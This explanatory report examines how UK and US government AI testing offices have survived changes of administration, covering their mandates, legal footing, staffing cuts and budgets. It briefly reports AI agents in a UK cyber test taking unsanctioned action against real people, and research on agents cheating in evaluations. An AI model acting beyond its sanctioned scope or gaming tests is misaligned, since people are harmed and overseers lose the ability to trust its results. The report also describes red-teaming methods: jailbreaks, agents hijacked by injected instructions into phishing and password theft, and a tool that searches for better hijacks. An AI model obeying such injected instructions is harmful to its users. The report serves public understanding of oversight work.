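# How well government AI safety capacity survives changes of administration

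## What government AI safety capacity is and how it can be lost

Government AI safety capacity is the staff, money, model access, tools and mandate with which a government can test advanced AI systems and judge their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first state-backed office for this work in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. Both offices have since changed names, so this report calls them the *UK institute* and the *US center*. The UK institute was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards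 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden, whose governments set up these offices, have both left power. A change of administration, meaning a new head of government whether or not the governing party changes, gives the new leader an easy chance to close, shrink or redirect a program that few voters have heard of. Sometimes a government changes its own mind. A *reversal* is any decision that removes all or part of the capacity. Readers need to know what these offices do and what their legal basis is to judge how much of the capacity has survived so far, and how much the chance of a reversal should lower the value a donor places on helping to build it.

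### One test, from access to findings

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published in October 2024, explains that for tests like this, staff design the experiments and even draft the report of results before they have access to the model, because the launch is often close and leaves little time for checking.

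The evaluators then need access that no customer gets. Developers train a commercial model to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator who gets a refusal learns something about the safeguard but very little about what the model could do for a person who got around it. So the institute asks for a "helpful-only" version without the trained refusals, a way to switch off other safeguards, the means to give the model extra training, and regular talks with the company's own testers. It also wants assurances that the company will not log the test questions. The institute gives each company and exercise a code name and limits who may see what.

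Because time is short, the institute described a tiered testing plan. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, specialists spend another week or two testing the model by hand. In the most serious cases, experts spend several weeks attacking the model, and sometimes a study compares people who use it with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

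The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in two ways, as it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first was a set of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was an attack on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

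The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it access to the network, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed on another simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial targets. The score was still climbing when the evaluators reached their budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so an office with a smaller computing budget would have reported that the same model was less capable.

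The findings go first to the developer, ideally while it can still alter the safeguards. In a later post, the AI Security Institute described the Mythos Preview work as testing before deployment. The findings also go to officials, and according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, they feed into the government's dealings with national security partners and international counterparts. The public got the figures above, along with advice to install security updates, control access and keep logs. Early on, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it would publish only a selection of its results and keep its methods confidential. It also said that it was "not a regulator" and bore no responsibility for a company's decision to release. A British evaluator who finds something alarming can therefore do little more than tell people who have the power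 to act.

The US center works in a similar way. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave the center versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from other agencies, gave regular feedback.

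### Access depends on consent

All of this depends on developers' voluntary cooperation rather than a power to demand their models. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the UK institute's collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and the US center also works through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a model passes a secret threshold, the government may ask its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive it. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order expressly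 authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A company that gives a government institute access to its models can also withhold it. In September 2026 Anthropic kept a newer model, Mythos 5.1, out of the UK institute's testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute was to receive the model later, too late for its findings to change the safeguards before launch. A foreign government can also interfere with access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release, and in October it dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US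 reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British capacity can therefore be at risk without the British government cutting a budget or rewriting a mandate, and a count of reversals by a country's own government would miss such an episode.

### What a government adds

Private groups, such as the nonprofit METR, also test AI models, and some do it well. Part of the case for government testers is that they can use classified information. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which facts matter, and those facts are classified. Anthropic says this is why it turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. Working with the department's laboratories, the two built a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless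 ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. That account does not mention the US center. American capacity is spread over several agencies, so damage to one office need not destroy all of it.

Governments also have standing with other governments. A private laboratory can send its findings to a foreign ministry, but it cannot make commitments for a state. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that by autumn 2026 the institute had assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with the US center, agreed to share research with its Australian counterpart, and taken part in an international network on AI measurement that met in Seoul.

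The argument from independence is weaker. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complain that safety claims about AI still come from the companies themselves or from assessors the companies pick. A government office has the advantage of not depending on those companies for work, but it is more exposed to the president than a hired assessor is. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so they would rather have a federal clearinghouse assign accredited private auditors than have an agency do the audits. How much a government office's exposure to the president matters depends partly on its legal footing.

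### Legal footings, from weakest to strongest

| Footing | Who can undo it | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A minister's decision | The same minister or the next one, by internal instruction | Nearly everything |
| An executive order | Any later president, by signature | Money, which only Congress can grant |
| A budget line | The legislature, by leaving it out next time | Next year's money, and often the details of the mission |
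| An authorizing statute | The legislature, by repeal | How much money comes each year |

The UK's AI Security Institute is near the top of the table, where the legal basis is weakest. Its website describes it as a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a science secretary could fold it into another division without asking Parliament. The US center's role as the main point of contact for the AI industry likewise comes from directions by the secretary of commerce. The testing process in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Order 14409) is one step more secure. To end it, a later president would probably have to revoke or amend the order, which people would notice but which would take only a morning.

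A statute takes longer to undo. In the United States, repeal needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A statute gives less protection in Britain, where a government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal any law it wants to. Only evidence about real offices can show whether a statute protects them in practice.

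In American law, an *authorization* permits a program to exist, often at a stated size, while a separate law called an *appropriation* provides the money, normally for one fiscal year beginning on 1 October. Congress can authorize an office and then provide no money for it. Most years, Congress misses the October deadline and tends to pass a stopgap that keeps spending near the old level. If it doesn't, much of the government shuts down until Congress passes funding. A small office's funding may be specified only in the explanatory text that accompanies the appropriation. Agencies usually follow this text, though it does not bind them as the law does.

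In Britain the Treasury holds a spending review every few years that sets each department's budget for several years. The 2025 review fixed day-to-day budgets up to the spring of 2029. Parliament still votes on the money annually, but a majority government practically never loses that vote. A British office can therefore hire staff and buy computing time with more confidence than an American one, whose budget is contested every autumn. However, the British settlement covers the whole department, so ministers can move money between its divisions, and a new chancellor can reopen the settlement. American funding is at risk more often, but more people have to agree to cut it.

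### Five ways to lose capacity

The mildest of the five kinds of loss is a change of name, which on its own is weak evidence of the other four. Eleven months after the US center dropped the word "safety" from its name, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release. It also said that it had renegotiated older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives, so more than the name had changed. A renaming is therefore a reason to check for the other kinds of loss.

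Identifying a narrower mandate requires comparing texts. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute in London listed its subjects as misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* currently directs the US center toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits AI systems that escape human control, though "such as" leaves room for them. The center must also assess foreign AI systems and help resist foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. A mandate can thus lose some subjects while gaining other duties, and in a small office the same people have to handle both those duties and safety tests. Because the instructions don't establish what staff actually do, they have to be checked against the tests the office runs.

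Staff and money can be counted, but the totals can hide a loss of capacity. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, but a headcount does not show whether the people who left were the ones who knew how to run the tests. The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If stronger models need longer and costlier trials, as the Mythos Preview results suggest, an office with flat funding falls behind even though nobody has decided to cut it.

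Independence is the hardest of the five to measure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and an informal arrangement leaves no document to compare with an earlier one. Publication is a rough substitute that anyone can count. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The center did ask for public comment on draft guidance on 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but guidance on how to test should be counted separately from test results. An office that stops publishing may still brief developers and officials as before, while outside researchers and the public lose nearly all of its value. Disclosures that embarrass an office also suggest independence.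 In 2026 the UK institute reported on its blog that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

When an office closes, its work may continue elsewhere, so the closure date, though easy to record, does not show how much capacity was lost. Order 14409 already lets the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decide which models count as dangerous enough for early government access. If the US center closed tomorrow, some cyber testing would probably continue under that order. The testing would be classified, and the director would both set the threshold and decide which models had crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes this arrangement because no outsider could catch a mistake. An office can also stay open after its best evaluators have left. In either case, measuring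 the loss requires finding out where the people, the test software and the agreements with developers ended up.

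## The US AI Safety Institute after the 2025 change of president

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Two days later his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the US AI Safety Institute. The institute would help her department carry out its duties under the order, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Its staff would develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide test environments for researchers, and work with similar institutes abroad, including Britain's.

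The order gave the institute its purpose but did not create it. Biden assigned the testing work to the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director (Federal Register, 2023). They had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and to start work on guidance for measuring dangerous capabilities. The order's passages on testing do not name an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set one up to do the work, so a later president could revoke the order without closing the institute.

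Biden also made some reporting compulsory, whereas the institute's own testing was always voluntary. He told the secretary to use the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Developers of the most powerful models had to report to the government on their training runs, their protections against theft and the results of their own red-team tests. Until the department set a different threshold, the requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

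### What the institute had by the end of 2024

The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from Biden's White House. Her NIST (2024) biography calls her a "driving force" behind the domestic parts of the executive order and mentions her work on his transition team. In May 2024 Raimondo published the institute's strategy. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support coordination among institutions in the field (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). The strategy came with a plan for a global network of AI safety institutes. The institute had also opened an outpost near San Francisco, where it hoped to recruit.

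The institute's most valuable asset was its access to models, which came from companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that let the institute test major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could have withdrawn after the election. But revoking Biden's order would not by itself have cancelled them.

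The institute got its most detailed instructions on 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Biden named the institute as the government's main point of contact with AI developers and told the Commerce Department to build an "enduring capability" to test frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two unreleased models and 270 days to send the president the first of its yearly reports. These deadlines fell in April and July 2025, so the next president would decide whether to enforce them.

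### January to May 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other Biden-era actions in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he ordered three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. He told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of American "global AI dominance", and asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

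The review could cover the institute, since NIST traced the office to Biden's order. But neither of Trump's orders closed the institute or mentioned it. The immediate loss was the presidential instruction to require reports from developers. The voluntary agreements did not depend on that instruction.

NSM-25 also outlasted the order. After the election, the Institute for Law & AI noted that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day, but that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations. Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda and left this one in force. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) shows that he replaced it only in June 2026, more than 16 months into his term. Until then, the institute had a president's written instruction to test unreleased models. The instruction is weak evidence that it did so in 2025, because the memorandum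 required staff to share their results with officials and developers but not to publish anything.

Kelly, the institute's director, left on 5 February 2025. She wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's future was "bright", but Dastin reported for Reuters that the administration's plans for it were unclear. Her departure is weak evidence about those plans, because a new president would be unlikely to keep a director who had helped write the order he had just revoked.

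The following week, about 100 countries met in Paris for an AI summit. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, which included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration canceled trips by the institute's staff and by other officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security. It had not singled out the institute, but the absence was still a setback for an office that had set out to build an international network. At the summit, the United States refused to sign the joint declaration, and Vance warned against "excessive regulation" (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). Britain also refused to sign but kept its own institute, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether a government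 means to keep testing models.

By late May the administration had drafted a new name for the institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* cited a source who had seen an early press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Axios also reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts earlier in the year. The proposed name still included "safety" on 29 May, but the word was gone five days later. Such a late change suggests that officials were still arguing about the name after they had decided to keep the office.

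### The mandate of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which limits he meant, because the testing was voluntary and no company had to follow the institute's guidance.

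The statement's list of tasks is more informative than the complaint. NSM-25 is the best text to compare the list with, because Biden's earlier announcements only outlined the institute's work.

| Task | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with developers | Main government point of contact | Main government point of contact | None |
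| Testing models | Voluntary and unclassified, before and after release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations | No mention of testing before release |
| Dangerous capabilities | Cyber, biological, chemical, "system autonomy" and others | "Demonstrable risks, such as" cyber, biological and chemical | Autonomy no longer named |
| Rights | Privacy, discrimination, free expression and personal safety, where appropriate | No mention | Dropped |
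| Guidance for developers | Safety, security and trustworthiness, including harassment and impersonation | Security, plus help with voluntary industry standards | Narrower |
| Reports | To the president at least once a year | No mention | Dropped |
| Foreign systems | No separate task | Adversaries' capabilities, hidden backdoors, foreign influence, adoption of foreign AI | Added |
| Work abroad | No separate task; other Biden-era plans called for cooperation with allied institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of AI standards | Advocacy added |

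The core of the institute's work survived. The center stayed in NIST and remained the industry's point of contact with the government. It could still sign agreements with developers and test for the three kinds of weapons-related risk that had most worried Biden's officials. Lutnick's list omits nuclear risk, but Biden had already assigned that subject to the Energy Department.

The missing tasks are harder to interpret, because a press statement is shorter than a presidential memorandum and leaves more out. Lutnick did not mention testing before release, but he did not forbid it, and the new agreements of May 2026 covered it. His omission of autonomy deserves more weight, because he could have included it by adding one word to his list of examples. Biden had asked the institute to check whether models could carry out malicious behavior on their own, and whether they could automate the development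 of other models with dangerous abilities. Lutnick also restricted the list to "demonstrable" risks, which makes it harder to justify work on dangers that no model has yet shown. However, NSM-25 still formally required tests for autonomy, and a commerce secretary cannot repeal a president's memorandum.

Testing foreign models is a smaller departure than the duty to resist foreign regulation. Biden's memorandum did not limit the institute to American systems, and a Chinese model that helps someone build a weapon is as dangerous as an American one. But Lutnick also wanted the center to assess "the state of international AI competition", which is a question of who is ahead. The duty to resist foreign regulation creates a conflict of interest. If the center found a serious flaw in an American model and a foreign government cited the finding to justify a new rule, the center would have to help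 argue against a rule based on its own evidence.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September 2025, the center published a report on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center's staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies.

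The security results were the most striking. In one test, DeepSeek's models carried out tasks for a user as agents in a simulated environment, while an attacker tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole the user's passwords. In another test, the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's trained refusals, and R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

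These are ordinary safety tests, and the work behind the hijacking test began before the new mandate. In a later post, NIST traced it to efforts that staff had described publicly about a year earlier, when the office still had its old name. The tests of cost, popularity and politics had less to do with safety. The evaluators found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. They also found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, performed similarly to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

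NIST's main finding on performance was that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The scores support this, but they also show how much the result depends on the choice of American model. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the benchmarks. The scores come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 report on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

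| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

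GPT-5 was far ahead of V3.1 at hacking but only slightly ahead on general knowledge. gpt-oss is a more natural comparison for DeepSeek because anyone can download and run either model. V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks in the full December comparison. A company choosing a model to run on its own computers might reasonably have preferred the Chinese model for its performance but rejected it because of security concerns.

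Lutnick used the report to make a stronger claim than its text supports. He announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A disclaimer in the report, quoted by MeriTalk, states that including models does not "assert their superiority over any other model". The report also notes that its measurements have known limitations. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Politicians could thus use the center's work in a way they could not use most of the institute's, which may have made the office less likely to be closed.

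The December report is some evidence that political demand did not dictate the results. The center reported that Kimi K2 Thinking got the highest score of any model in the mathematics test above, ahead of GPT-5. It also reported that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An office that wanted only to embarrass Chinese developers would have had little reason to include either finding.

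### Same work under a new name, or new priorities?

Chinese models with downloadable weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's answers) can be tested without their developers' help, so the two published evaluations do not show whether American companies were still giving the center early access. The best evidence of continued access is the renegotiation of older agreements, which NIST announced in May 2026. There would have been nothing to renegotiate if OpenAI and Anthropic had ended their agreements in 2025, but the announcement does not show how often they let the center test unreleased models that year.

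There is less evidence about staff. Kelly had left, and in June 2025 NIST itself had an acting director and acting heads in several other senior posts, according to slides it presented to an advisory committee (NIST, 2025). The center clearly kept or replaced enough technical staff to run 19 benchmarks on seven models by September and to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking within about five weeks of its release. NIST's news list also shows that a team at the center was publishing on how to measure AI systems. The international network continued too, but without "safety" in its name, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

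Observers disagreed from the start about what the renaming meant. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the center's primary role looked "more or less the same" and that it would still evaluate models, work on voluntary agreements and serve as the industry's contact. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, went further. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Carson also wanted Congress to give the center more resources and authority, so he had a reason to present it as intact.

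Carvao (2025) took the opposite view in an opinion piece a month later, arguing that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". He relied on the language of the announcement, and the center had not yet published the DeepSeek report when he wrote.

That report supports part of Carvao's argument. The center spent scarce staff time on prices, download counts and party narratives, which matter more to competition between countries than to how dangerous a model is. But "above all" goes too far, because the center also tested how easily an attacker could turn an agent against its user, which evaluators who cared only about competitiveness would not have needed to do. Carvao also overstates how accountable the institute used to be to the public. Under Biden's memorandum, it reported to the president, other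 agencies and developers, and had no duty to inform the public.

Carson and FedScoop were closer to the truth in 2025 about cyber risks and weak safeguards, because the center kept using the methods. Carvao has the better case on long-term risk. NIST's summaries of the DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations cover hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. Some of those skills would help a model act maliciously on its own or build other dangerous models, but neither summary reports a test of whether the model would try to do so.

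## Staff cuts and budgets at NIST, 2025 to 2026

The AI Safety Institute came close to losing much of its staff in February 2025, four months before it received a new mandate. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff of CHIPS for America, the program that subsidizes semiconductor factories and research. Axios' sources said all of NIST's probationary employees (recent hires still in their trial period) expected to be dismissed, and Axios described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted".

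Other outlets differed on how certain the cuts were. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number of firings at up to about 500 and said that some employees had already received verbal notice. It also said that officials had not settled the scope and that the institute's staff "could" face cuts. A day later, Fortune (2025) wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for".

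On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number on the reported list. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Axios did not explain why the number was so much smaller, but noted that other agencies had asked dismissed employees to return after finding that critical work was suffering. A court later ruled that the government's mass firings of probationary staff were illegal, but it did not order agencies to reinstate many of them.

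### How NIST shrank anyway

Most people who left NIST in 2025 were not part of that dismissal. Using federal personnel data, Zhang (2026) showed in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* that more than 700 people left during the year. About 80 of them took deferred resignation, an offer to resign early and keep full pay until 30 September, or until the end of the year for those who could retire. NIST completed no formal layoffs. If none of the 73 dismissals was reversed, roughly 550 people must have retired, resigned in the ordinary way or left for some other reason. Zhang gives no separate count of retirements at NIST.

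NIST replaced hardly any of the employees who left. The administration froze federal hiring in January 2025 and later extended the freeze indefinitely. No science agency in Zhang's analysis hired the equivalent of more than 2% of its workforce that year. NIST's workforce fell by 17%, compared with about 10% for the civilian government, 15% for the Energy Department and more than 30% for the National Science Foundation. NIST's losses were heavy but fairly typical of a science agency, which suggests that most of them resulted from a general effort to shrink the government rather than hostility to AI testing.

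Fortune put NIST's headcount at roughly 3,400 before the cuts. A 17% fall would leave about 2,800. But 700 departures, with little hiring to offset them, would be a fall of more than 17% from 3,400, so the personnel data probably start from a larger workforce.

### Why a new office is exposed

Probation in the US civil service usually lasts one or two years, and agencies can dismiss employees more easily during that time. Bloomberg Government notes that it can also apply to people who have recently been promoted, so experienced officials may be easier to dismiss too.

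An order to dismiss everyone on probation does the most damage to the newest offices. Suppose an office hires at a steady rate from the day it opens, nobody leaves, and probation lasts a year. After 15 months, which was about the institute's age in February 2025, 80% of its staff would still be on probation. If probation lasted two years, all of them would be. With one-year probation, an old agency that replaces 5% of its staff each year would have about 5% on probation. These figures are hypothetical, and they overstate the share on probation in an office that borrowed established staff from elsewhere in the agency.

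The reported list fits the pattern. It covered about 15% of NIST's workforce, but 57% of the CHIPS staff who worked on incentives and 67% of those who worked on research and development, in a program Congress had created only in 2022. GZERO Media made the same point about the AI Safety Institute, which was even newer. The federal government had also been hiring AI specialists quickly. According to Lawfare (2025), the Biden White House reported 250 such hires by October 2024, and a federal task force planned to hire more than 500 experts in the year to September 2025. Few of these people could have finished probation by the time Trump took office.

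This exposure declines as staff complete their probation, but it returns with any expansion. If the US center uses a larger budget to hire people in 2028, many of them will still be on probation when the next president takes office in January 2029.

### Losses in the US center

The figures above cover NIST as a whole, so they don't show how many people left the center. Its first director had left before the dismissals. Axios' report that NIST dismissed no technical staff in March 2025 is the best evidence that the mass firing missed the people who test models. The report does not cover those who resigned after spending two weeks expecting to lose their jobs, and people with these skills can easily find work in industry.

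The center's output suggests that it kept enough technical staff to do its work, though it probably had trouble adding more. By March 2026 its staff had built a system that automatically searches for better ways to hijack AI agents, and had published research on how agents cheat in evaluations, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). They had also collected about 400 responses to a request for information on securing agents. At the end of the presentation, NIST asked outside advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that summer that it was hard to hire testing experts who could earn more in the private sector, as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

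The count is firmer for the center's neighbor, the Information Technology Laboratory, where NIST develops methods for measuring the performance and trustworthiness of AI systems. Its director, Kevin Stine, told a federal advisory board on information security that the laboratory had lost about 89 employees in a year and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory therefore lost nearly a quarter of its staff, which is worse than the agency's average. Some of these people worked on encryption and other subjects, so the share lost from AI work may have been smaller or larger, but looking only at the center would miss part of what happened to the government's AI safety capacity.

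### What the White House asked for and what Congress gave

For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, more than a sixth of its 2025 level. Congress rejected the cut and gave NIST $1.847 billion, including $1.25 billion for research, according to a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee. Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months after the fiscal year began in October 2025 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

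These totals greatly overstate what NIST had to spend on its own work, because members of Congress earmarked more than a third of the money for particular outside projects. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13.3 million, or 1.6%. Stine told the advisory board that these were "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen. The table's figures come from *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST's budget and policy directors, Gates and Szakal (2026), except for the center's 2025 figure, which comes from FedScoop.

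| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Of which the US center | 10 | 11.0 | 28.0 | No figure given |
| Research earmarks | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Support for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction, including earmarks | 87.8 | 385.9 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
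| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Earmarks add to the strain on staff. NIST has to manage the grants but can keep 1% of construction earmarks for administration and nothing from research earmarks, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026).

The center's own funding hardly changed. Congress gave it "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, and FedScoop reports the same amount for each of the two previous years. Gates and Szakal give $11.0 million as the current level without explaining the difference. Because "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, NIST could spend less on the center without going against Congress's instruction.

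For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $28.0 million for the center, more than two and a half times the earlier amount. It also proposed cutting total funding for laboratory programs by 14%. Because the center's money comes out of that total, funding for everything else in the laboratories would fall by 16%, from about $833 million to $701 million. The request is good evidence that the administration no longer wanted to underfund the center, if it ever had. But the money was for the center's new mandate. Gates and Szakal list its purposes as including the adoption of American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance", along with tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and the analysis of Chinese models.

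### Where the 2027 money stands

Congress has not yet passed the fiscal 2027 appropriation. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May 2026 in a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The bill rejects the cut to manufacturing support but gives the laboratories slightly less than the White House requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill on 12 November 2026. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for the center.

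NIST is running on stopgap funding. The House voted 370 to 48 on 1 September for a measure that lasts until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). At the end of November, Congress had not finished any of the 12 annual spending bills, and Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The administration had reportedly suggested extending the current measure to 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February.

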